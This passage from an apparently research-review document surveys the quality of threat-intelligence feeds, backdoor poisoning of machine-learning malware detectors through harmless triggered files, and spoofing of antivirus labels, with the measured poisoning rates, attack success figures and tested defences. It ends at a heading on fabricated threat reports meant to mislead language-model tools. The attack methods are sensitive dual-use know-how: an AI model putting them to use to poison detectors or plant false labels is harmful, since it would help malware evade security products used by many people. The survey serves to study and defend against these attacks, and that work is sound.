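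These solitary entries could all be mistakes, but Li and colleagues were able to check the scanners against a network telescope, a block of about 16 million mostly unused addresses that records whatever arrives there. In three months it recorded more than 20 million scanning addresses. The feeds together contained fewer than 2% of these, yet 85% of the addresses in the feeds also appeared in the telescope's records. So the feeds mostly listed addresses from which scans had apparently come, but each covered a tiny part of the total. Even among scanners that had tried more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses, the feeds listed only about 10%.

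File hashes overlapped even less. The largest of the eight hash feeds that Li and colleagues studied contained 944,257 hashes, and more than 99.99% of those they could compare were in none of the others. In a sample from this feed, half of the hashes belonged to files that VirusTotal had already scanned with no detections. The feed came from Facebook's sharing platform, and Li and colleagues suggest that it may have concentrated on threats to Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions, that antivirus companies cared less about. Another possible explanation is that many of the entries were wrong, and the comparison is not enough to distinguish between the two.

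Expensive feeds do not solve the problem. High-end commercial subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, got access to two leading vendors' feeds through a researcher who was interning at a customer. They compared the indicators each vendor had published for 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator did appear in both, the second vendor added it about a month after the first, on average.

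To avoid understating the overlap, Bouwman and colleagues counted two listings as a match even if they were up to 360 days apart, whereas Li and colleagues had assumed that an address stays relevant for 30 days. Errors in matching hacking groups could still have lowered the figure. Vendors invent their own names for these groups, and the researchers relied on a public list to match them. If the list equated two different groups, they would have found little overlap for a reason unrelated to coverage. But the overlap was also close to zero when they compared the complete feeds, so a few wrong matches are unlikely to explain the result.

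More recent evidence supports this. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, used a language model to extract information from 13,308 public threat reports covering two decades and 1,626 vendors. They found that any two vendors usually overlapped very little, both in which groups they covered and in what they published about the same group. The model missed or misread some indicators, and the researchers merged two names for a group only if three of five reference lists agreed, so they probably missed some overlap. Vendors also publish only some of what they know, and they have little reason to write up a campaign that a competitor has already described in detail.

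An entry's absence from a second vendor's feed hardly changes the chance that it is false. Suppose a feed has 10,000 entries, of which 500 are false, and a careful second vendor independently finds 3% of the true entries and none of the false ones. The two feeds then share 285 entries. Of the 9,715 that appear only in the first feed, 500 are false, which is 5.1%, compared with 5% for the feed as a whole. Removing every unconfirmed entry would eliminate all 500 false ones, but also 97% of the true ones.

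### Why agreement can be false

In the same example, an entry that appears in both feeds is certain to be true, because the second vendor did its own research. If that vendor instead copies 300 entries at random from the first feed, about 15 of them will be false, the same 5% as in the first feed, and a match is no longer evidence that an entry is true. The customer sees roughly 300 shared entries in either case, and cannot tell from that number whether the vendor did its own research.

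Copying is difficult to detect from outside. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses in a small feed called Dangerrulez were also in a much larger one, Badips, and that Badips had listed 88% of those shared addresses first. Dangerrulez might have copied Badips, or Badips might have had more contributors and detected attackers sooner. They found no clear pattern in the timing across the other pairs of feeds, but note that this does not rule out copying, since a feed can mix copied entries with its own.

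Galloway and colleagues could observe sharing directly because they had marked the indicators. They found loops in which one company analysed a program, another analysed the copy it left behind, and the results returned to the first. About half of the runs they recorded happened more than three days after submission, mainly because of these repeated submissions to the central services. They warn that re-shared indicators and labels can "create the illusion of consensus", and advise researchers to account for companies' dependence on one another when deciding how many detections make a file malicious. The same problem arose a decade earlier, when antivirus companies copied one another's verdicts on crafted files.

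Feeds can overlap little even when companies copy a lot from each other, because most indicators never leave the company that extracted them, while a minority pass through a central service and spread widely. An indicator that appears in many feeds may therefore have spread from one well-connected source. Credibility scores for written reports could be inflated in the same way if they rise with agreement between sources, regardless of where each source got its information.

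Feeds can agree on a false indicator without copying each other. During the Tor scans, unrelated networks each received packets bearing the relays' addresses. If ten of those networks had reported the same relay, a defender could have confirmed that all ten reports were honest and independent, even though the relay had not sent the packets. The network telescope that Li and colleagues used can likewise record a packet's return address but cannot establish who sent it, so some of the 20 million scanning addresses may have been forged.

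Some errors can be detected without comparing feeds. Li and colleagues found that 33 of the 47 feeds had listed at least one address that no network was using at the time. An unused address cannot have tried to log in to anything, because logging in requires a completed connection. In one spam feed, 78.7% of the addresses were unused, but its provider may have included them deliberately, as some spam lists do. Li and colleagues also found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, which a company would not want its firewall to block. Checks like these are easy to run, but they would not have protected the Tor relays, whose addresses were in use and not well known.

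A list of Tor addresses to ignore, like the one Morris circulated, would have protected the relays, but it would also have hidden any real attack launched from a compromised relay. Listing an address only after it had completed a connection would also have excluded the relays, but it would have missed many genuine scanners, which often send an opening packet, record the reply and never complete the connection.

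## Backdoors planted in malware detectors through harmless-looking files

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a malware detector using only harmless, correctly labelled files, as Severi, Meyer and colleagues showed in the laboratory in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020). The attacker adds a trigger to ordinary programs and submits them to a sharing platform. Antivirus engines correctly find nothing wrong with them. A vendor that trains on these files gets a detector that treats the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the same trigger to real malware, and the detector lets it through.

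Researchers have demonstrated such backdoors only in detectors they trained themselves. There is no known case of one in a deployed product.

### Results on Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps

Most of the experiments used EMBER, the Windows dataset that takes its labels entirely from VirusTotal votes. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. Severi and colleagues trained two detectors on it: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and a neural network. They chose the trigger with the help of explanation tools, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's verdicts. They then measured how much triggered malware each poisoned detector caught. They included only malware that the clean detector had caught, so detection before the attack was 100% by definition.

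With 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, the tree-based detector caught less than 3% of the malware carrying the trigger, compared with about 31% with 1,500 poisoned files. Its accuracy on ordinary files stayed near 98.6%. The neural network was harder to backdoor and needed a larger trigger, but at 1% poisoning it caught only about 5% of the malware carrying the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary files stayed near 99.1%.

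In these tests the researchers edited the feature values directly. A real attacker has to change the program itself without breaking it, and cannot set many of the features at will. Severi and colleagues built a tool that alters actual Windows files, but it could control only 17 of the 2,351 features. When they limited the trigger to those 17 and poisoned 1% of the data, the tree-based detector still caught between 56% and 83% of the malware carrying the trigger in one set of tests, depending on the kind of trigger. They describe the restricted attack as slightly less effective, though the loss looks larger in these figures. They also report that doubling the number of poisoned files made up for much of the loss.

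The researchers also tested attackers with less knowledge. When the attacker designed the 17-feature trigger on a substitute detector, the two real detectors caught about 55% and 57% of triggered malware. The weakest attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous trigger. That attack reduced detection by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and about 40 points at 4%.

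The tool failed to add the trigger for the tree-based detector to 25 of 100 harmless programs, usually because the file was already too large. The other 75 still behaved harmlessly, and two antivirus products did not change their verdict on any of them. Malware broke more often, with 93 of 100 samples showing malicious behaviour in an automated test before the change and 47 afterwards. This breakage matters less to an attacker who writes the malware and can adjust it until it runs.

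Severi and colleagues tested the attack on a random forest, another model built from decision trees, using Contagio, a set of 10,000 PDFs. At 1.5% poisoning, the model caught about 21% of triggered malicious documents on average, although results varied a lot at lower poisoning rates. For Android, they used a linear model, which adds up a weight for each feature, and Drebin, a set of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. At 2% poisoning, this model caught 42.9% of the triggered malware, and its accuracy on ordinary apps fell by no more than 0.03 percentage points. In both tests, the researchers made only changes meant to keep the files working.

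### Protecting one family or one file

A backdoor that works for any malware does more than most attackers need and leaves a larger trace in the model. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that an existing test for backdoored models could distinguish detectors poisoned by Severi's method from clean ones fairly well. They reasoned that malware authors care little about protecting anyone else's malware, so they designed a backdoor meant to work for only one malware family.

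The researchers tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, using a neural network as the detector. The poisoned files made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. For each of ten randomly chosen malware families, between 74% and 98% of the samples carrying the trigger got past the detector. The F1 score on ordinary apps stayed between 92.3% and 92.8%, compared with 92.6% for a detector trained without the poisoned files.

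The backdoor was less selective than intended. When Yang and colleagues added the trigger to other families' malware, between 9% and 66% of it also evaded detection, depending on which family the attack was meant to protect. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data, the success rate fell from 95% to 49% for one family, but only from 98% to 95% for another. The researchers also built triggers into working apps and report that the attack remained effective.

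The experiment used a random split of the apps into training and test sets so that changes in malware over time would not affect the results. A deployed detector, however, has to judge malware newer than its training data. The experiment therefore shows that a selective backdoor is possible, but not how well it would survive a year of new malware and updates.

An attacker could also protect a single malicious file. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) ran 23,400 trials on EMBER, each aimed at one malware sample. To reduce detection of the chosen sample to zero, they had to poison an average of 7.5% of the training data for a neural network and 8.7% for LightGBM, or roughly 45,000 to 52,000 files. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. They also tested real samples of WannaCry,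 the ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017. At 8% poisoning, the detector missed the copies carrying the trigger.

Hiding one file took far more poisoned data than hiding a whole family. Shapira and colleagues attribute the high poisoning rate to the small number of features they could alter without breaking a Windows program. They also compared their method with a cruder attack on whole families. At 1% poisoning, the cruder attack cut LightGBM's detection of the chosen family from 95% to 47%, but overall accuracy fell from 98% to 95%, which a vendor would probably notice.

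### Thirty files among 600,000

Later work needed far fewer poisoned files. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (2023), Tian, Qiu and colleagues used a neural network trained on EMBER, as Severi and colleagues had, but poisoned only 30 files, or 0.01% of the harmless files and 0.005% of the whole training set. The detector then caught only about 0.01% of the malware carrying the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 99.3%. In one test, a single poisoned file was enough to plant the backdoor.

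In those experiments, the attacker knew the training data and the model. Tian and colleagues then limited the trigger to 16 features that they could control in real Windows files, and made the poisoned files from separate data. Thirty poisoned files still reduced detection of triggered malware to 0.018%. On a set of 275,000 Android apps, 100 poisoned files reduced it to 0.045% under similar limits. The attacker still knew the detector's features and model type, and the separate data came from the same collection as the training data.

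The attack was much less effective when the researchers prepared it on a neural network and used it against LightGBM, even with thousands of poisoned files. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how tree-based models split their data. This matters because an outsider may not know which kind of model a vendor uses.

They also found that adding more poisoned files sometimes made the backdoor weaker. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, since a few well-chosen files can do more harm than thousands of others.

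### Detectors that hardly learned the trigger

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied MalConv and AvastNet, two neural networks that learn their own features from a program's raw bytes. Both detectors had first been trained on malware collected between 2015 and 2017. The researchers then updated them with malware from 2018 and mixed in harmless programs that carried a trigger, a fixed sequence of bytes.

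The poisoning barely affected MalConv. Even when poisoned files made up 30% of the update, it missed at most 8.5% of the triggered malware, compared with 4% of the same samples after an update without poison. AvastNet was more vulnerable, but its results were erratic. With the longer trigger, its miss rate reached 39% at 5% poisoning, then rose and fell unpredictably as the researchers added more poisoned files. With the shorter trigger, it peaked at 32%, and only at a 30% poisoning rate, which D'Onghia and colleagues consider unrealistic. When they also gave the attacker control over the labels, both detectors missed about 90% of triggered malware. Correct labels therefore made this simple attack much less effective.

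The same study describes a second attack, tested on MalConv, that was much worse for defenders. The trigger was a pattern in the network's internal features, which different bytes could produce in different files. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model needed only 32 poisoned files (0.1% of the update, by the researchers' count) to get all 4,000 triggered malware samples past the detector. An attacker who knew only the network's design got 32% of the samples through at a poisoning rate of 9%. Access to a fifth of the original training data raised that share to 38% at a poisoning rate of 3%.

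The perfect result therefore requires something close to a copy of the vendor's model. D'Onghia and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get one by reverse-engineering the product or through a leak. Either is possible, but an anonymous uploader would normally know much less about the model.

The attack's success can depend as much on the dataset as on the attacker's knowledge. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, tested variants of Severi's attack on LightGBM with 1% poisoning, using the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER. With harmless files picked at random, the variants got 6% to 78% of triggered malware past the detector on the 2018 data, but only 3% to 17% on the 2024 data. With harmless files that resembled malware, success on the 2024 data rose to between 67% and 99%.

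Older results on EMBER may therefore overstate how easily a careless attacker would succeed today, but careful attackers still seem to do almost as well. Utomo and colleagues worked only with numerical features and did not modify any real files. A standard filter for unusual files also removed nearly all the poison in the most successful variants, although some slightly less successful variants mostly escaped it. *RAMP* (2026) describes another attempt to make each poisoned file more influential.

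### The argument over poisoning rates

The amount of poisoned data needed varied very widely between studies. The table's last column gives the share of malware carrying the trigger that got past the detector.

| Study and setting | Detector | Poisoning rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, features edited freely | LightGBM | 1% | Over 97% |
| Severi and colleagues, 17 features and a substitute detector | LightGBM | 1% | About 45% |
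| Yang and colleagues, one Android family | Neural network | 0.1% | 74–98% |
| Tian and colleagues, 16 features and known model type | Neural network | 0.005% | Over 99.9% |
| Shapira and colleagues, one chosen file | Neural network | 7.5% | Always missed |
| D’Onghia and colleagues, simple trigger | MalConv | 30% | 8.5% |
| D’Onghia and colleagues, internal trigger and full knowledge | MalConv | 0.1% | 100% |
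| D’Onghia and colleagues, internal trigger and known design only | MalConv | 9% | 32% |
| Utomo and colleagues, random files from 2024 | LightGBM | 1% | 3–17% |

Researchers disagree about which of these poisoning rates an attacker could reach. Nguyen (2025), in slides on repairing poisoned malware detectors, assumes that a stealthy attacker stays below about 0.5% to 1%. Some earlier attacks needed far more. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes one that had to contaminate 15% of the training data to make a detector miss over 80% of selected malware.

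Shapira and colleagues criticised Severi's low poisoning rates. They argued that the attack works so well with so few files only because the researchers could edit features freely, and that it becomes far less effective under real-world constraints. The criticism is partly fair, since the most striking results do come from edited feature values. But Severi and colleagues also altered real programs and reported the weaker results themselves. Tian's later experiments make the criticism less persuasive, because 30 files were enough even with a trigger limited to features that real files could carry.

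Shapira's own attack has a more obvious problem of scale, since by their estimate an attacker would need to upload a few million files to be certain of success. They suggest that a large company or a state could do this with a network of hijacked computers, or could hide the trigger in a popular code library so that other people's software would carry it. They did not try either method.

In a commercial training set of 100 million files, a 1% poisoning rate means a million files, 0.1% means 100,000, and Tian's 0.005% means 5,000. The sender who attacked Microsoft's automation in 2013 submitted about 2,300. Even a million files might not stand out by number alone, though it would be harder to hide that they came from the same source. VirusTotal was receiving roughly half a million new files a day that no engine flagged, so a million spread over a year would be about 0.5% of them.

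It is also unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned files matters more. The experiments used training sets of at most about 600,000 files. If 30 poisoned files would still work in a training set of 100 million, almost anyone could supply them, but if the attacker must keep the share constant, even Tian's attack would become a large operation.

### Whether vendors train on strangers' harmless files

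All of this assumes that a vendor trains on harmless files from strangers, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. Severi and colleagues argue that vendors need crowdsourced files mainly because harmless software is so varied. It includes programs that companies write for themselves, many versions of popular applications, and the output of different compilers. Tian and colleagues considered using only harmless files with a known origin, but concluded that modern models need so much data that developers "may have to take the risk".

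The Milan group's experience suggests that both sides are partly right. D'Onghia and colleagues gathered about 280,000 harmless programs from clean Windows installations and online software repositories, without using a crowdsourced feed. But they could not find enough to train their detectors with harmless files outnumbering malicious ones by a realistic margin. A large vendor is better placed than a university because it can also use software from its customers' machines. A small company with few customers would probably depend more on public feeds.

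A vendor that buys a public feed does not have to train on all of it. D'Onghia and colleagues suspect that vendors discard many uninteresting samples because they receive so many each day. Discarding files at random would not help much, because the proportion of poisoned files would stay the same. A vendor that prefers programs found on many customers' machines would exclude most of an attacker's uploads, but it would also exclude rare legitimate software.

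The attacker must also know roughly which features the detector uses, which Severi and colleagues list as a limitation. Tian and colleagues concede that attackers may not realistically have this knowledge, but point out that some features are so useful for recognising malware that most developers will include them. An attacker could prepare several backdoors for different feature sets, although each would need its own poisoned files.

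A successful backdoor would still not guarantee an infection. These detectors usually examine a file before it runs, and commercial products combine them with other checks, such as signatures and monitoring of what a program does. The experiments measured whether malware got past one model, so they probably overstate how often it would get past a whole product.

### What retraining does to a backdoor

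Regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to insert poison, but it can also remove an existing backdoor, depending on how the vendor retrains. A vendor that starts again from its full collection of files will include the old poison, so the detector can learn the same association again. The association may fade if the vendor instead continues training the existing model on new, clean files.

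D'Onghia and colleagues found that retraining on a small clean dataset neutralised their simple triggers, including those they had planted with false labels. They did not report the same test for the more sophisticated attack. More specialised repairs also exist. One, described in *PBP*, reduced attack success from 100% to almost zero using 1% of the training data and also worked against Jigsaw Puzzle.

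Training a detector on the attacker's malware may not protect it from a backdoor. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on about two thirds of the target family's samples, correctly labelled as malicious and without the trigger, alongside the poisoned harmless files. The backdoor still worked on 88% to nearly 100% of samples with the trigger across the three families they tested.

That experiment did not include malware that contained the trigger and was correctly labeled. A vendor would begin collecting such samples once the attacker used the backdoor and victims or other security tools caught some of the files. The next training set would then contain the trigger in both harmless and malicious files, which should make it a less reliable sign of harmless software. A backdoor might therefore work for only a limited time after the attacker first uses it, depending on how quickly somebody notices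 the missed malware and how often the vendor retrains.

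## Antivirus labels that attackers can change

The backdoor attacks rely on antivirus engines labelling the attacker's files correctly. Label spoofing instead makes the engines label a harmless program as malware or malware as harmless. Researchers have changed the VirusTotal verdicts on real files by altering the files, and have measured in the laboratory how such errors affect detectors. No public evidence shows that a deployed detector has learned from a spoofed label.

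### Why a small change can reverse a label

Antivirus engines combine several techniques, but much of their scanning still looks for signatures, such as the hash of a known malicious file or a short sequence of bytes from one. A single match can be enough for an engine to label a file malicious, whereas a machine-learning detector usually combines evidence from the whole file. Suppose an attacker changes 100 bytes in a malicious program of a million bytes. If those bytes include the sequence an engine looks for, the engine's label changes to benign. The input to a detector that uses byte counts as features barely changes, because the attacker has altered only 0.01% of the file.

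The training set then contains a file that is almost identical to the original in the features the detector uses, but has the opposite label. If the attacker supplies enough of these copies, the detector learns to misclassify the original. The attacker never has to change the original, so this attack needs no trigger. The attacker may not need to know anything about the detector either, because the attack targets the antivirus engines, and anyone can submit files to those.

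False labels can lead a detector to block a competitor's product as malicious or let malware through as benign. The sender who attacked Microsoft in 2013 also planted fragments of detection patterns in clean programs, but the damage in that case came from automatically written signatures.

### Harmless Android apps labelled as malware

In *Trust Under Siege* (2025; published in a journal in March 2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues spoofed the labels of Android apps with a method they call AndroVenom. They added a small, well-known malicious file to legitimate apps, in a place that common feature-extraction software ignores, without giving the apps any harmful behaviour.

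They uploaded 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. The added file therefore caused the detections. Many dataset builders require fewer than 13 detections to label an app as malware. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a threshold of four.

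In a separate test, Lan and colleagues installed 19,067 altered apps on emulated phones running nine antivirus products without internet access. Every app was flagged by at least one product. The researchers report an average detection rate of 2%, which is hard to reconcile with this, since detection by only one of the nine products would be a rate of 11%.

Whether the engines made a mistake is debatable. Each app contained a known malicious file, and a person checking the app might want to know that. The label becomes harmful when someone trains a detector on it. The detector's features leave out the added file, so it can associate the "malicious" label only with the legitimate app.

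Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning to measure the damage, rather than upload thousands more files and pollute data that other people use. They took about 40,000 apps, half of them malware, and described each using three established methods. Drebin lists an app's permissions, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. MaMaDroid records which kinds of function call tend to follow one another, and MalScan measures how central particular functions are in the app's network of calls. The researchers relabelled some of the harmless apps as malware, trained several models, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data.

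Relabelling harmless apps as malware makes a detector miss more real malware. The detector gives each app a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold, which the defender sets to keep false alarms under a limit. Training on the mislabelled apps makes the detector give harmless apps higher scores. The defender then has to raise the threshold to stay under the limit, and more malware scores below the new threshold.

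The table shows the percentage of malware that each model caught at two limits on the false positive rate (FPR).

| Features and model | Clean, 0.1% FPR | 1% poisoned | 20% poisoned | Clean, 1% FPR | 1% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 23.4 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 57.3 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 91.3 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 7.9 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 46.7 |
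| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 40.8 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 56.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 81.6 |

At 1% poisoning the effect was small. Under the looser limit, no model lost more than two percentage points. Under the stricter limit, the neural network lost nearly 12 points, but its results had a standard deviation of more than 13 points even without poison. At 20% poisoning, the linear model and the neural network became almost useless under the stricter limit. That required about 6,600 mislabelled apps, or roughly 40% of the harmless apps in the training set. A developer would probably notice the problem well before that.

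### Making a detector flag one chosen app

A much smaller attack was enough to make detectors flag one particular app. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok, created slightly different variants of its features, labelled them as malware and added them to the training data. With five variants, or 0.015% of the training set, and a false positive rate of 1%, four of the five models flagged the real TikTok app in every run, and the neural network flagged it in 80% of runs. Detection of other apps barely changed at this setting.

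The results were much more mixed at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Five variants still made the two random forests flag TikTok in 90% and 80% of runs. The boosted trees never flagged it with five variants, flagged it in half of the runs with 50, and needed 500 to flag it every time. The linear model never flagged it, even with 1,000 variants. The neural network flagged it in 20% to 60% of runs, with no clear trend.

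The looser limit helps the attacker because it lowers the alarm threshold, so the target's score doesn't have to rise as much. Commercial products probably need a limit nearer 0.1% or lower because they scan so many harmless files. The result for five variants is therefore less worrying than it first appears, although the random forests were vulnerable at both limits.

The simulation used a single target app, and the variants existed only as rows of numbers. Lan and colleagues describe how someone could make real clones with similar features, but did not build and upload any for this test. The VirusTotal experiment shows that real apps can receive false labels, and the simulation shows that a few false labels can mislead a model. Nobody has yet traced a real altered app from upload, through someone else's dataset, to a model's wrong verdict.

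TikTok would also be an unlikely victim in practice. Altering an app invalidates the developer's digital signature, and Lan and colleagues note that antivirus companies could exempt apps whose genuine signatures they keep on a list. A vendor would surely put TikTok on the list, but it might well omit a small developer's app with a few thousand users.

### Spoofing Windows files in both directions

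AndroVenom depends on a blind spot in the detector's features, and it can only make harmless apps look malicious. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang and colleagues tried to remove both restrictions. Their method, Bi-Iocane, alters the fragments of Windows malware that antivirus engines react to, or copies such fragments into harmless programs. The attacker does not need to know anything about the detector.

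They first tested 13 antivirus engines separately on their own computer. On average, they got an engine to label 91% of malware files benign by changing fewer than one byte in 10,000. Getting engines to label harmless programs malicious was harder. They found usable fragments for only ten engines, and those ten labeled 86% of the altered programs malicious.

They then combined the 13 engines into a miniature version of VirusTotal and used its labels to train eight detectors, ranging from models that read raw bytes to models that treat a program as a picture. The data consisted of 241,070 files, and the targets were 30 malware files and 30 harmless programs. For each target, the researchers added between five and 100 altered copies with the wrong label. With five copies, the detectors misclassified 56% of the original targets on average, with individual rates from 23% to 85%. With 100 copies,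 the average rose to 92.08%, and every detector misclassified at least 87%. The average F1 score on clean files was 97.37%, compared with 97.43% without poison.

Yang and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 0.06%, which is the rate for each target. They attacked all 60 targets in the same training set, so poisoned files made up 3.711% of it, or about 6,000 files. An attacker with one target would need only 0.06%. The researchers tested this case on two files, the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus, and all eight detectors got both wrong. The test was small, but it suggests that the attack doesn't depend on the larger total.

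The rule for combining the engines' votes also matters. A file counted as malicious if any of the 13 engines detected it, so an attacker had to fool all of them to disguise malware but only one to make a harmless program look malicious. Even so, attacks using harmless programs succeeded less often, at 87.5% compared with 96.7% for disguised malware. Yang and colleagues suspect that adding fragments for several engines at once changed the harmless programs enough for detectors to tell the copies from the originals.

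The 60 targets came from the test set, so the detectors had not trained on the correctly labelled originals. A real vendor would have many correctly labelled copies of well-known malware, and training on these would make its detector more likely to classify that malware correctly. The experiment doesn't show how many altered copies an attacker would need in that case.

### What the test on VirusTotal confirmed

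Yang and colleagues also submitted the 60 targets to VirusTotal before and after altering them. The average number of detections for the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.9, which is enough for a malicious label under most published rules. False "malicious" labels are therefore possible on the real service.

For the malware, the average fell from 52.4 detections to 29.4. A file with 29 detections would still be labelled malware under any ordinary rule, so the test did not show that the method can get malware labelled benign on VirusTotal. The high success rate for disguised malware therefore depends on a labelling service with 13 engines, while VirusTotal has more than 70. The researchers estimate that fooling all of VirusTotal's engines would still require only small changes to a file, but they call this estimate rough and did not try it.

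The researchers had studied only 13 engines, so a drop this large means that, on average, at least ten others also changed their verdicts. The engines may rely on the same signatures, or the companies may have copied signatures from each other, as antivirus companies did in the past. Either way, an attacker who learns to fool a few engines may fool several more without extra work.

A dataset builder could respond by requiring more detections, but this shrinks the dataset. In *LAMDA* (2025), a study of Android malware over time, raising the threshold from four engines to ten removed 58% of the malware samples. A threshold of ten would not have helped much against AndroVenom, whose apps averaged 13 detections. A high threshold can also mislabel malware. If a builder counts a file as malware at 30 or more detections and as benign otherwise, an altered malware file with 29 is labeled benign.

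Two separate thresholds, like those of the original EMBER dataset, are safer. A typical altered file from the VirusTotal test would have had too many detections to count as benign under EMBER's rule and too few to count as malicious, whether the attacker was disguising malware or making a harmless program look malicious. EMBER2024's lower threshold could easily have admitted the harmless programs as malware. But the stricter rule also excludes many genuine files that antivirus engines disagree about, which are often the most useful for training a detector.

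### Wrong labels without a poisoning campaign

Malware can acquire a benign label even if nobody intends to poison anything, because malware authors constantly modify their programs to escape detection.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used automatic tools to modify tens of thousands of Windows malware samples so that detectors would miss them. They then trained a LightGBM malware detector on data that included some of the modified files, varying both the number of files and the share falsely labelled "benign". The share of modified malware that evaded the detector rose from 26.1% with none of these files in the training data to 92.8% when mislabelled ones made up 0.5% of it. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at about 99.6%.

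The same kind of files made the detector stronger when they were labeled correctly. In this dataset, adding modified malware generally still helped when a tenth of it was mislabeled, but evasion rose well above its starting level when a fifth or more was mislabeled.

The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% probably overstates the usual danger. Košťál and Jureček set the labels themselves and, for the 92.8% figure, gave every added file the wrong one. In their own tests on VirusTotal, most of the leading antivirus products still caught the modified malware fairly well. The detector was also overfitted, meaning it had learned the peculiarities of a narrow dataset. On their second, more varied dataset, it caught only 28% of the malware. A detector trained on that second dataset started with an evasion rate of 72.9%, so it had much less room to get worse. It still benefited from the added files when a fifth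 of them had the wrong label.

Another reason for the dramatic result is that the same tools produced the modified files in both the training data and the test. The detector may have learned only that traces of these tools indicate harmless software, which would amount to an accidental backdoor. Malware modified in some other way might not have evaded the detector as often.

Random labelling errors seem to do less harm than targeted ones. In *CITADEL* (2025), an Android malware detector kept an F1 score above 88% when the researchers flipped up to 20% of its training labels at random. Random errors are scattered among many correctly labelled files, whereas an attacker can concentrate errors around one target. *LAMDA* similarly warns that errors related to a file's features are more harmful than evenly spread ones. However, F1 also barely moved in the successful label-spoofing attacks, so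 a good score under random errors does not rule out serious mistakes about particular files.

### Defences and their cost

Deep KNN, a defence that Lan and colleagues tested against AndroVenom, looks for false labels by comparing each training sample's label with those of its nearest neighbours, the files most similar to it. The table shows the results for the attack on TikTok with 100 variants, using 11 neighbours and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Attack success is the percentage of runs in which the model flagged TikTok.

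| Features and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Deep KNN | Malware caught, no defence | Malware caught, Deep KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 80 | 0 | 86.8 | 69.3 |
| Drebin, neural network | 30 | 80 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100 | 0 | 55.5 | 9.2 |
| MalScan, random forest | 100 | 0 | 62.6 | 12.7 |

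The defence stopped the attack on three models, but two of those then caught hardly any malware. Detection fell similarly when there was no poison to remove, from 58.9% to 12.1% for the MaMaDroid model. The defence made the attack on the neural network more successful. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack still worked in at least 90% of runs on every model.

Lan and colleagues think Deep KNN failed because the variants are so alike. Each variant's nearest neighbours are mostly other variants with the same false label, so its own label doesn't look wrong. If they are right, the defence might do better against a smaller attack. With only five variants, at most four of a variant's 11 nearest neighbours could be other variants, and the labels of the other seven could reveal the error. The published results cover only the attack with 100 variants.

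Six other defences did little against Bi-Iocane. Five of them removed the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious, and the sixth trained detectors on separate parts of the data and combined their votes. With labels from the 13 engines, they reduced the attack's average success from 92% to between 82% and 87%. When Microsoft Defender was the only source of labels, success fell from 98% to between 89% and 93%. The largest drop was from 100% to 55%, when a filter was used with one of the image-based detectors. In a few cases success rose. For example, voting raised it from 87% to 95% for a detector that reads raw bytes.

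Despite these results, the filters may have caught most of the poison. With no defence, 25 copies per target gave the attack an 82% success rate, about the same as 100 copies achieved against the best filter. That filter could therefore have removed three quarters of the copies. Yang and colleagues do not report how many poisoned files each filter caught, or how the filtered detectors performed on clean files. A defence probably has to remove nearly all the copies to be useful, since even five per target succeeded more than half the time.

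Changing the features might take less work than filtering. Lan and colleagues suggest that detectors should also read the parts of an app that they currently ignore, which could allow a model to detect the added file. This would not stop Bi-Iocane, which does not depend on ignored parts of the app. Its weakness is more likely to be repetition, because the attacker has to get dozens of near-identical files into the training set for each target. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number or weight of such copies and recording where files came from, but they did not test whether either measure would stop the attack.

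## Fabricated threat reports and scoring sources by credibility

Attackers can also mislead security tools with text alone. Many tools collect threat reports automatically, and a language model can write a plausible false one in seconds. Researchers have tested such text on security professionals, on a database of attacks and on the filters that select posts for analysts. Others have tried to score documents by credibility so that an AI assistant relies on the more credible ones.

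### Ten professionals and an early language model

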